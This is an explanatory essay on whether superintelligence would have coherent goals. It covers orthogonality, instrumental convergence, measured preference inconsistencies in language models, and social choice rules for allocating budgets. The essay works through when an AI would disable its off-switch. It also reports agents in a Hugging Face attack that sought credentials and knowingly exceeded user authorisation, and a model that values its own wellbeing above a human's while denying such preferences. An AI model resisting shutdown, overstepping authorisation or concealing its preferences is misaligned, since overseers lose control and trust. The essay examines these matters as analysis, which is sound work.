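*Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* tries to supply the example that Yudkowsky asked for. A scientist decides to search for alien life. The search could lead to a Nobel Prize, a friendly first contact or an invasion, and the scientist has no idea which is most likely. The search therefore belongs near both the top and the bottom of the scientist's list of preferences, yet choosing it is not a mistake. The post concludes that a superintelligence capable of real discoveries must have incoherent preferences. This doesn't follow, because decision theory uses lotteries to represent choices that could turn out very well or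 very badly, and a scientist who values the search for its own sake has an ordinary preference. The post also argues that no probabilities would be reasonable here. That may be true, but it is a problem with the scientist's beliefs rather than their preferences. Some readers found the post's formal model hard to follow.

### Pressure towards consistency

Shah and Thornley show that a superintelligence would not have to maximise expected utility in any interesting sense. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent in principle. She replies that people mostly want to know what is likely, and that inconsistency could still make some kinds of behaviour less likely than others.

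Her main point is that an agent's coherence depends on what is going on inside it. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, then gets 1 dollar off by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars for a worse membership than the original 5-dollar one. One could invent a utility function that this sequence maximises. But if the program works by favouring better memberships and lower prices, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. Both the program and its makers then have a reason to change it. An assistant that doesn't waste money would also tend to outcompete it.

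Grace expects changes of this kind to make an agent less conflicted without giving it entirely new goals. A program that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to adopt one exact sequence of trades as a goal. The agent will also pursue its goals more forcefully because it no longer undoes its own work. Similarly, a company that keeps changing chief executives, each with different plans, gets less done than one that keeps to any single plan.

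The strength of this pressure is unclear. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may lie in the relations between thousands of choices. The likely losses must be large enough to be worth avoiding. The agent must treat those losses as a reason to change, and it must be able to change its own preferences. AI Impacts adds that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. Grace observes that humans still fail Allais's test after hundreds of thousands of years. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) found signs that smarter animals, people, organisations and machine learning models tend to be less coherent.

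A newer defence relies less on the theorems and more on training. An agent that keeps undoing its own steps scores worse on long tasks, so training makes this behaviour less likely, whatever preferences the agent could have had in theory. The attack on Hugging Face gives this some support, because hundreds of agents worked towards related aims for days and wouldn't have got far if they had kept undoing their own steps.

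This is a better argument than the original, but it supports a narrower conclusion. It adds the premise that the system cares mainly about future outcomes, and the support for that premise is that developers choose to reward outcomes. Training also acts only on what the grader measures. A system rewarded for finishing software projects could become very consistent about software but still change its views on how to share a health budget when the question is worded differently. Researchers can measure whether present models show consistent preferences of that kind.

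### Intelligence and goals

Even a perfectly consistent superintelligence could have terrible goals. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis, which is that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

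For example, changing one line of code could make a route planner find the way home with the fewest hills instead of the quickest way, using the same map and the same search. Making the search a thousand times faster would improve both routes, but it wouldn't make a planner set to find the quickest way start avoiding hills. Similarly, an optimiser for the health ministry could work with any value of *w*, the weight on a year of life in the poorest region, and would be just as capable if *w* were zero.

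The thesis has some obvious exceptions, which is why Bostrom wrote "more or less". A very simple system can't hold a very complicated goal, and a system that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about which goals are possible, and is little help in predicting which are likely. Human writing and later training both shape a language model's goals, so those goals are hardly random.

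### Why different goals might lead to similar behaviour

A companion idea, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same things as means to those goals. Omohundro described such tendencies in 2008, and Bostrom developed them. Whether a system wanted to cure malaria or make paperclips, it would be more likely to achieve its goal if it kept running, kept that goal, became more capable and acquired more resources.

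A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this is meant to work. A system has a 90% chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running and no chance if people switch it off. There is a 20% chance that they will. Its overall chance of success is therefore 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it could disable the switch without risk, the figure would rise to 90%, whatever the goal was.

But disabling the switch usually carries some risk. Suppose the attempt has a 30% chance of failing, in which case people will certainly shut the system down. Its chance of achieving its goal would then be 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, so it would do better to leave the switch alone. With these numbers, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 20%. A more capable system would fail less often, which is why the theory is more worrying for superintelligence than for a present-day agent. The system's goals matter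 too. A system whose only goal is to finish this year's budget gains little from controlling next year's, and for one whose goals include accepting correction for its own sake, disabling the switch would count as a loss.

Most people would accept a weak version of instrumental convergence, which says that time, money and computing power help with most goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the fear that AI will take power from humanity requires a strong version, and that none of the leading defences establishes one strong enough. The agents that looked for credentials during the attack on Hugging Face fit the weak version, but they do not confirm the strong one, because nearly all of them were copies of the same model working on the same kind of test. To show that goals of every sort lead to power-seeking, researchers would need to see it in systems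 with very different goals.

### Whether a rational mind would discover what is right

Kant's moral philosophy conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. He held that the moral law binds every rational being, whatever it wants, and that reason can move such a being to act. If he was right, a superintelligence might reason its way to morality much as it would reason its way to new mathematics. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would eventually conclude that paperclips weren't worth making and stop making them.

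People who hold this view can point to cases where argument seems to have changed what people want. Some slaveholders freed their slaves after reading the case against slavery. Preferences can also seem irrational even when they are consistent. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday, knowing exactly how much the agony will hurt. His preferences can satisfy all four axioms, but Parfit thought them plainly irrational, and most readers agree. If a consistent preference like this can be irrational, a goal of making paperclips might be too.

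Hume, by contrast, thought that reason tells people what is true and how to get what they want, but can't by itself give them a desire. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. On this view, a superintelligence whose only goal was to sell paperclips could know everything about human morality, including which arguments people find moving, and use that knowledge only to pursue that goal.

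Bostrom doesn't have to settle this dispute because his thesis concerns intelligence, by which he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Parfit's man may be irrational in some deeper sense, but he could still be a brilliant engineer. A superintelligence with a similar blind spot could outwit everyone who tried to correct it.

Expecting a superintelligence to become good through reasoning requires four assumptions: that there are moral truths independent of what anybody wants, that reasoning can find them, that knowing them would move the system to act, and that this motive would override whatever goals the system got from training. Each assumption has serious defenders, but the last two are harder to accept for a machine. A person who becomes convinced that cruelty is wrong usually has some sympathy that the argument can appeal to. The agents that attacked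 Hugging Face often wrote that they were exceeding what the user had authorised and carried on anyway. A Kantian could fairly answer that those agents were not rational enough to count, but then no present system can support the view that reasoning would make a superintelligence good.

The orthogonality thesis holds if even one of those four assumptions fails for the minds in question. However, it does depend on skill in choosing means being separable from good judgement about ends, which is less obvious for a mind than for a route planner. A superintelligence that could question every theory in physics could presumably question its own goal as well. The usual reply is that it would have to judge the goal by some standard, and if its only standard is the number of paperclips, the goal will meet it.

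Both sides could also be partly right. Minds that are indifferent to morality may be possible, while the ones people build learn some moral concern from human writing and from training. In that case, a system's good behaviour would come from what it had learned, and more intelligence would not guarantee it. It would also be hard to tell whether a system had discovered moral truth or had only learned to talk as if it had, because people would get many of the same answers either way.

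### What "purely rational" leaves open

Suppose the health ministry asks two superintelligences to choose between programmes A and B. Both satisfy all four axioms, and they agree on how many years of healthy life each programme would add. One counts every year equally and chooses A. The other gives extra weight to years in the poorest region and chooses B.

Neither system has made a mistake in its reasoning. Each has consistent preferences, so no one could use a money pump on it, and each has chosen the best means to its goal. If "purely rational" means consistent and effective, both are purely rational, and more intelligence would only make each more certain of its own answer. They could bargain, or one could overpower the other, but the facts about the two programmes would not have settled the dispute in either case.

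If moral truths exist and reason can find them, at least one of the two may be wrong about *w*, and a better reasoner might discover which. Even then, it might be true that several weights are acceptable, or that the people who live with the decision should choose the weight themselves. Without such truths, somebody has to choose *w*, and the system's rationality doesn't determine who.

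## How consistent the choices of present AI systems are

Researchers can test the preferences of language models, though not yet those of a superintelligence. They ask a model to choose between two outcomes, repeat this thousands of times with different pairs, and check whether the choices fit a single ranking. "Preference" here means a tendency to choose one outcome over another, and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

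### Measuring a model's preferences

Much of this research follows or disputes a method that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues set out in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They collected 500 descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They asked the model to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the options because some models tend to pick a particular letter. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they used a program to select which ones to ask about, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or had rarely been compared.

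The researchers then fitted an average utility, *μ*, and a variance, *σ*², to each outcome. The predicted chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into about 84%. Suppose a clinic has an average utility of 1, a bus line has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula then predicts that the model will choose the clinic 84% of the time.

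To check the fit, the researchers hold back some of the model's choices and see how many the fitted utilities predict. Guessing would get half right. A high score means one ranking, with some noise, describes the model's choices well.

### Consistency and capability

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and found that the fitted utilities predicted the choices of more capable models better. They also checked sets of three outcomes for cycles, which break the axiom of transitivity. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

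The same method gives exchange rates between people. The researchers fitted a curve, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, to a model's utilities for different numbers of lives, *N*, in each country. In an invented example, *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and so do ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

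The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied roughly that rate. They also traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and ranked the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. In the health ministry's terms, these rates are values of *w*, the weight on one group relative to another, and presumably nobody at OpenAI chose them. According to Mazeika and colleagues, asking the model directly about such preferences may produce a denial.

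### Changing the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, again asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, but let it answer on a scale. On a four-point scale, the model had to lean towards one country or the other, and its answers again produced a hierarchy of countries. When the scale had a fifth point in the middle for "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

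Mazeika and colleagues had a partial answer to this kind of objection. They noticed that when they offered GPT-4o 3,000 dollars or a car, it picked "A" whichever of the two was labelled "A". It reliably took the money when they raised the sum to 10,000 dollars, and the car when they lowered it to 1,000. They concluded that the model always picked "A" when it was indifferent. Their method averages over both orders, which counts such answers as a tie. The hierarchy of countries therefore can't come only from a habit of picking one letter. It may be a weak tendency that disappears when the model can decline to choose, or the neutral answer may be a polite one the model learned in training.

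A model's leanings and its indifference could both matter in practice. If a ministry had money for only one programme, a model in charge of the budget would have to lean one way, even if it would otherwise say it had no preference. But the ministry could tell the model to toss a coin whenever it was indifferent, and then its hierarchy of preferences might never affect anyone.

Smaller changes to a question can also alter the answer. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the results by more than the standard deviation between human respondents from different countries. In a separate test with job applications, some of a model's ratings changed considerably when it was asked to explain its reasoning before giving them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments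 Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also reports large inconsistencies that depended on the form of the question and the model, and recommends checking a model's judgments against real people's where possible.

These findings seem to conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' own checks, in which the rankings of GPT-4o and a smaller version barely changed across seven languages, different labels and deliberate typing errors. The outcomes being compared probably explain part of the difference. Almost any method will rank a fall in poverty above an asteroid strike, and a few hundred such easy comparisons keep the ranking stable. Most of the hard choices in a budget are between things of similar value, where a small shift in how they are valued can reverse the decision.

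### Cycles and reversals

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test. They had an AI model write six variants of each of 100 outcomes, three that weakened whatever made the outcome worth choosing and three that strengthened it. They compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A consistent model should choose a stronger version at least as often as a weaker one. If a model prefers a clinic to a bus line, but the bus line to a better clinic, its preferences form a cycle, because it also prefers the better clinic to the ordinary one.

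On average, only 59.5% of the series stayed in the right order throughout. The best result was 80.1%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Models that compared two versions directly picked the stronger one about 97% of the time, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the failures. The test is strict, though, because losing a single trial out of 20 could fail a series. Most series still rose overall, so the models seem to have rough preferences with many small reversals.

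The reversals were most common for outcomes about religion and personal freedom, and least common for those about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the contradictions in their training text on subjects where people disagree. If so, models are least consistent on some of the questions that people most need politics to settle.

Random noise could produce some cycles in a model's choices even if the model had a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise was enough to explain the cycles. They asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but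 strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers found significantly more inconsistency than noise around any one ranking would produce, even when they kept the wording and order fixed.

They propose that a model often switches between several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose it follows each of these a third of the time:

- clinic, bus line, flood wall
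- bus line, flood wall, clinic
- flood wall, clinic, bus line

An AI model that switches between different rankings of the same projects can choose a clinic over a bus line two times out of three, the bus line over a flood wall two times out of three, and the flood wall over the clinic two times out of three. Voters can produce the same cycle in an election. If a ministry asked such a model only once, the answer would depend on which ranking the model used that time.

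Chawla and colleagues interpret the rankings as different perspectives that the model absorbed from millions of writers. That may be true of the moral dilemmas, but it took the equivalent of nearly five rankings to describe one model's answers about city populations, which have nothing to do with values. For the dilemmas, the number ranged from one to almost five, depending on the model. It was between two and three for human answers, but those came from many different people.

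### From choices to behaviour

In most of these studies, the choice has no consequences for the model, but in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to start the task they chose. The models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones. They also avoided questions that asked for ethical judgments. Both tendencies would be drawbacks in a system that ran a public budget, which involves tedious work and ethical judgments.

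More capable models produced fewer cycles when choosing between questions to answer, with a correlation of −0.67. The correlation weakened slightly, to −0.60, when the researchers removed six models that strongly favoured the first or second option. For professional tasks, removing such models left a correlation of only −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because they think cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. Mazeika and colleagues would treat consistently choosing the same position as indifference between the options and average it out. The apparent link between capability and consistency therefore depends partly on how researchers interpret this behaviour.

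A consistent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does in other situations. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as competitions, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Judges preferred work done for an outcome the model ranked high over work done for one it ranked low in 51.2% of comparisons, no better than chance. The judges could detect extra effort, because urging the models to do well raised the quality of their work.

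This is good evidence that the models don't pursue their preferred outcomes in everything they do. It is less reassuring about allocation, because a model that decides which patients to treat would be making choices like the ones in the preference tests. Its exchange rates could affect those choices even if they don't motivate it to write better essays.

### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether a model that gets something wrong goes wrong in the same way each time. They split error into two parts:

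error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a district should receive 100 million, and three systems each answer the question twice. The figures are invented.

| System | Answers (millions) | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Random share |
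|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90, 90 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Second | 86, 98 | 92 | 64 | 36 | 100 | 36% |
| Third | 90, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

All three systems have the same total error, but the first underfunds the district every time, while the third is right on average. Averaging several independent answers would greatly reduce the third system's error but wouldn't reduce the first's. For the second, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 36 to 9 and leave the 64 from bias unchanged.

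The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer, they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still had a larger random share, although they were about as accurate. In most cases, though, allowing a model more reasoning overall slightly reduced the random share.

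Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, the share of errors that were random decreased on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a curve. As these models got larger, their systematic error shrank faster than their random error.

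Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, the random share of error can rise even as a system becomes more reliable. If bias² fell from 64 to 4 and variance from 36 to 16, total error would drop from 100 to 20, while the random share would rise from 36% to 80%.

The split also requires a known right answer, and a health budget usually doesn't have one, unlike an exam question. The researchers believe their tasks had well-chosen objectives, but they warn that if developers train a model on a badly chosen one, systematic error could come to dominate as the model improves.

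The tested models date from 2025 or earlier. The later attack on Hugging Face doesn't look much like an industrial accident. But the agents involved could correct one another, and random errors build up mainly when nothing corrects them.

### Dividing goods between people

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) tested whether models follow established rules of fairness when they divide resources. Under equitability, everyone values their own share equally. Envy-freeness means nobody would prefer someone else's share. The maximin rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

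In an invented example, Ana values a piano at 90 and a bicycle at 20, and Ben values them at 60 and 30. If Ana gets the piano and Ben the bicycle, Ana has 90 and Ben has 30. If they swap, Ana has 20 and Ben has 60. The first division is better under maximin, because the worse-off person has 30 instead of 20, but the second is more equitable, because the gap is 40 instead of 60. In both divisions, whoever gets the bicycle envies the other.

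Suppose there is also 60 in cash. If Ana gets the piano and Ben gets the bicycle and all the cash, each has 90 and neither envies the other, so the division satisfies all three rules. If they split the cash equally instead, Ana would have 120 and Ben would have 60, and Ben would envy her.

Hosseini and Khanna found that the models' answers didn't match human preferences about distribution and that the models failed to use money to reduce inequality. Some models behaved very differently when they picked from a menu of divisions instead of writing their own. A government that used such a model would therefore have to choose how to pose the question, and whoever wrote the menu would partly determine the allocation. These were general-purpose models, unlike the systems researchers have trained specifically to design redistribution.

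Attitudes to risk affect allocation too, since a cautious system would spend more on flood walls. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured models' preferences from the probabilities they assign to each possible answer. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, every model avoided risk, but some much more than others. Two ministries with the same budget and forecasts could therefore get different advice if they used different models.

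Human choices are an unsteady standard for judging those of AI systems. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) notes that people often hesitate and disagree about which patient should receive a kidney, even in controlled experiments. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes that individual answers to such questions are often unstable. If people were close to evenly split on a question, a model that matched the average human answer could still be wrong to give it with confidence.

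### Inferences about more capable systems

The case for expecting a superintelligence to be consistent rests partly on the trends that Mazeika, Wang and their colleagues found. Those trends come from comparing models that differ in training as well as capability, and the pattern is less clear within a single family. In Ajayi and colleagues' test, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 kept 58.2% of the series in order when it reasoned first, the middle version 74.3% and the largest 58.6%.

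Training and reasoning may matter more than size. GLM-4.5 scored 10.1% when it had only learned to predict text and 79.5% after further training, although the researchers had to measure the earlier version differently. Reasoning more than doubled the score of the smallest GPT-5.4 model, from 25.3%. Developers could probably make a system much more consistent by rewarding consistency, so the cycles in present models are weak evidence that future systems will have them. Random errors in present models are also weak evidence about future systems, because a developer can reduce them by averaging many answers before the system acts, at least when there is time.

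Training can change a bad exchange rate like GPT-4o's, but making a model more consistent would not correct it. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and report that this reduced its political bias, including on questions outside its training. They first had to decide whose votes to use, and chose equal numbers of simulated Democrats and Republicans.

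## Choosing what to maximise

A system with perfectly consistent preferences still needs an objective to maximise. When many people share the resources, the objective has to combine their welfare into one score, using a rule that economists call a social welfare function. Several such rules are reasonable, and they can lead to very different allocations even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### Three ways to divide 100 units

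Suppose a government has 100 units of a resource to divide between two people, A and B. A's welfare from receiving *x* units is 2√*x*, and B's welfare from receiving *y* units is √*y*. The square roots mean that each extra unit helps less than the one before, and the 2 means that A gets twice as much welfare as B from the same amount.

One objective is the sum of their welfare, 2√*x* + √*y*. The sum is largest when a small extra amount would help A and B equally. That amount adds welfare at a rate of 1/√*x* for A and 1/(2√*y*) for B. These rates are equal when *x* = 4*y*, so A gets 80 units and B gets 20.

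Another objective is the product, 2√*x* × √*y*, which is largest when *x* and *y* are equal. A third is the welfare of whoever is worse off. The government maximises that by moving units to the worse-off person until 2√*x* = √*y*, which means B has four times as many units as A.

| Objective | Units for A and B | A's welfare | B's welfare | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 80 and 20 | 17.9 | 4.5 | 22.4 | 80 |
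| Product | 50 and 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 | 100 |
| Worse-off person | 20 and 80 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 | 80 |

Each division is the best possible by its own objective but falls short on the other two. A faster computer could find all three sooner, but it could not choose among them without a further rule, which somebody would also have to choose.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

The example assumes that a unit of welfare means the same for A as for B. Their choices can't establish this, because the scale of a person's utility scores is arbitrary. Nothing B chooses could show whether B's welfare is √*y* or 2√*y*.

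The difference greatly affects which division maximises the sum. If B's welfare is 2√*y*, each person gets 50 units, and if it is 4√*y*, B gets 80 and A gets 20. Whoever uses this rule has to compare the size of one person's gains with another's. They don't need to know who is better off overall, because adding 10 to B's welfare at every level wouldn't change how the units are divided.

The product avoids the problem of units. It increases when one person's welfare doubles and the other's falls by less than half, whatever scale each is on. But it needs a zero point. If B had a welfare of 10 before receiving anything, the product would be largest with 75 units for A and 25 for B.

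The worst-off rule requires somebody to judge who is worse off, but not by how much. Squaring both people's welfare scores would not change its answer of 20 and 80, because the scores would stay in the same order. The sum of the squared scores would be largest if A got all 100 units.

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that such comparisons had no scientific basis. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, quotes his remark that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Many economists then fell back on the Pareto criterion, under which a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In the 100-unit example, B can gain only what A loses, so the criterion can't rank any division above another, not even an equal split above one that gives A everything.

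Robbins probably went too far. People compare welfare all the time, and a nurse who treats the patient in the most pain first isn't guessing at random. A superintelligence with better measurements might make such comparisons much better than a nurse, but it would still need to know what to count as welfare. For example, a man who has grown used to hunger may report being as satisfied as a well-fed neighbour. He is equally well off if welfare means satisfaction, but worse off if it includes health.

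### Arguments for the sum and for the worst-off

The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for maximising the sum in the 1950s. In the first, a person chooses a society without knowing who they will be in it, and has an equal chance of being anyone. Someone maximising expected utility would choose the society with the highest average utility. In the example, the average is 11.2 when A gets 80 units, 10.6 when A and B split the units evenly, and 8.9 when B gets 80. If the number of people is fixed, the division with the highest average also has the highest sum.

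Harsanyi's second argument is a theorem. If each person's preferences and society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, including the health ministry's *w*, the weight on a year of life in the poorest region. Harsanyi needed the first argument, or something like it, to make the weights equal.

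Sen objects that the sum ignores how welfare is distributed. Suppose B gets less out of each unit because of a disability. Maximising the sum then gives B fewer units too, which leaves B even worse off. The economist Peter Diamond attacked the theorem's assumption that society should obey the axioms. If two patients would benefit equally from one kidney, the sum is the same whether a hospital picks one of them or tosses a coin. Many people think the coin is fairer, and a society that agreed with them would break the independence axiom.

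Rawls used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) but reached a different answer. His choosers don't know who they will be, or even the odds of ending up in each position. They are choosing permanent basic rules for a society, and they have to be able to live with the result wherever they end up. Rawls thought they would refuse to gamble and would choose rules that make the worst position as good as possible.

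Harsanyi replied that nobody could live by such a rule, since a person who always guarded against the worst outcome would turn down a better job that required a flight. The rule also ranks a tiny gain for the worst-off person above a huge gain for everyone else. Rawls answered that he meant it for a society's basic institutions, not for small decisions. He also measured people's positions by goods such as income and opportunities rather than by welfare. If the 100 units were income, 50 each would be the best split by his own measure.

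Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about how to treat ignorance. Someone who treats unknown odds as equal has good reason to follow Harsanyi, while someone who thinks ignorance calls for extreme caution will be closer to Rawls. A superintelligence could explain the consequences of both attitudes in great detail, but neither is a mistake in calculation that it could correct.

Maximising the product of people's utilities, an idea from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, tends to favour compromises. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but the product is higher for the first option.

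### Asking people to vote

People could leave these formulas alone and vote on the budgets themselves. Suppose three councillors rank three budgets, which favour hospitals, schools and roads.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Hospitals | Schools | Roads |
| David | Schools | Roads | Hospitals |
| Emma | Roads | Hospitals | Schools |

Two of the three councillors prefer hospitals to schools, two prefer schools to roads, and two prefer roads to hospitals. This is the same kind of cycle that a language model can produce by switching between consistent rankings. If the council votes on two budgets first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the budget.

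The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that they can't occur when the options lie along a line and every voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If three voters want tax rates of 20%, 30% and 45%, 30% beats any other rate.

Dividing money among the voters themselves is harder. Suppose three people split 100 units by majority vote and each wants as much as possible. In any division, at least one person has a share, and the other two could both gain by splitting it between them. They have a majority, so every division loses to another.

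#### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that majority voting is not the only method with this kind of problem. He considered every possible rule for turning individual rankings into a ranking for the whole group, and asked whether any rule could meet five conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- Ordering: the group's ranking covers every pair of options and contains no cycles.
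- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single person's preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of two or more people chooses among three or more options.

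The theorem applies to a superintelligence as much as to a council, because it covers any rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one. A system could ignore the voters and always impose the same ranking. That would satisfy every condition except weak Pareto, since the system would keep its ranking even when every voter disagreed.

Most real voting methods give up independence, and there are many ways to do so. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, show how much the choice of method can matter, using 23 voters and three options. With the three budgets as the options, their example looks like this:

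| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Hospitals | Schools | Roads |
| 4 | Hospitals | Roads | Schools |
| 9 | Schools | Roads | Hospitals |
| 4 | Roads | Hospitals | Schools |
| 2 | Roads | Schools | Hospitals |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Roads win with 25 points, against 24 for schools and 20 for hospitals. Instant runoff eliminates roads, the option with the fewest first places, and hospitals then beat schools by 12 votes to 11. The three majorities form a cycle, so a method called ranked pairs drops the narrowest one, hospitals over schools, and schools win.

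So any of the three budgets can win from the same votes, depending on the counting method. A computer can count the votes perfectly under every method, but people have to decide which one to use. Still, Lehtinen argues in *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory* that Arrow's theorem has no far-reaching consequences for democracy if one of the theorem's conditions is unacceptable anyway.

#### Sen's way out

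Arrow's rules use only people's rankings of the options. In the 100-unit example, A likes the 80/20 division best and the 20/80 division least, while B ranks them the other way round. These rankings don't include B's welfare of only 4.5 under the 80/20 division, or how much A would lose under the 20/80 division.

Sen showed that the impossibility disappears if a rule also receives welfare scores that are comparable between people. One rule could then rank options by total welfare, and another by the welfare of the worst-off person. Both would rank every set of options without cycles, respect unanimity, have no dictator, and compare any two options using only people's welfare under those two.

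This requires a value judgement about how to compare people. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic judgment vs sophists economists and calculators* notes that Arrow's framework excludes such judgements. But according to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's award, a theory that uses only rankings can't be used to draw worthwhile conclusions about inequality. Once people accept comparisons, they have to choose among several possible rules, including all three from the 100-unit example.

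### Learning the objective from human feedback

AI developers seldom write down a social welfare function. They usually train language models on people's judgments, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Evaluators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The predicted chance that an evaluator picks answer *y* over answer *z* is

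1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

This method treats differences between evaluators as random errors in judging a single right answer. If the evaluators want different things, the reward model still combines their preferences into one ranking, whether or not anyone intended it. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a model free to score each answer separately, this ranking is the same as a Borda count's, which orders answers by how often evaluators prefer each one to another answer picked at random.

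Suppose 100 evaluators judge an AI system's suggestions for spending a city's surplus. Sixty prefer a hospital to a school, so the hospital scores higher. Then the system suggests another version of the school, which everyone ranks just below the original. Evaluators prefer the hospital to either school 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. They prefer the original school to the hospital 40% of the time and to the new version 100% of the time, so its average is 70%. The original school now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about the hospital.

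Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers in large groups of similar answers, but developers have to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies. The Borda count also tends to favour answers that few people strongly dislike. That could suit a budget, though critics say it rewards blandness.

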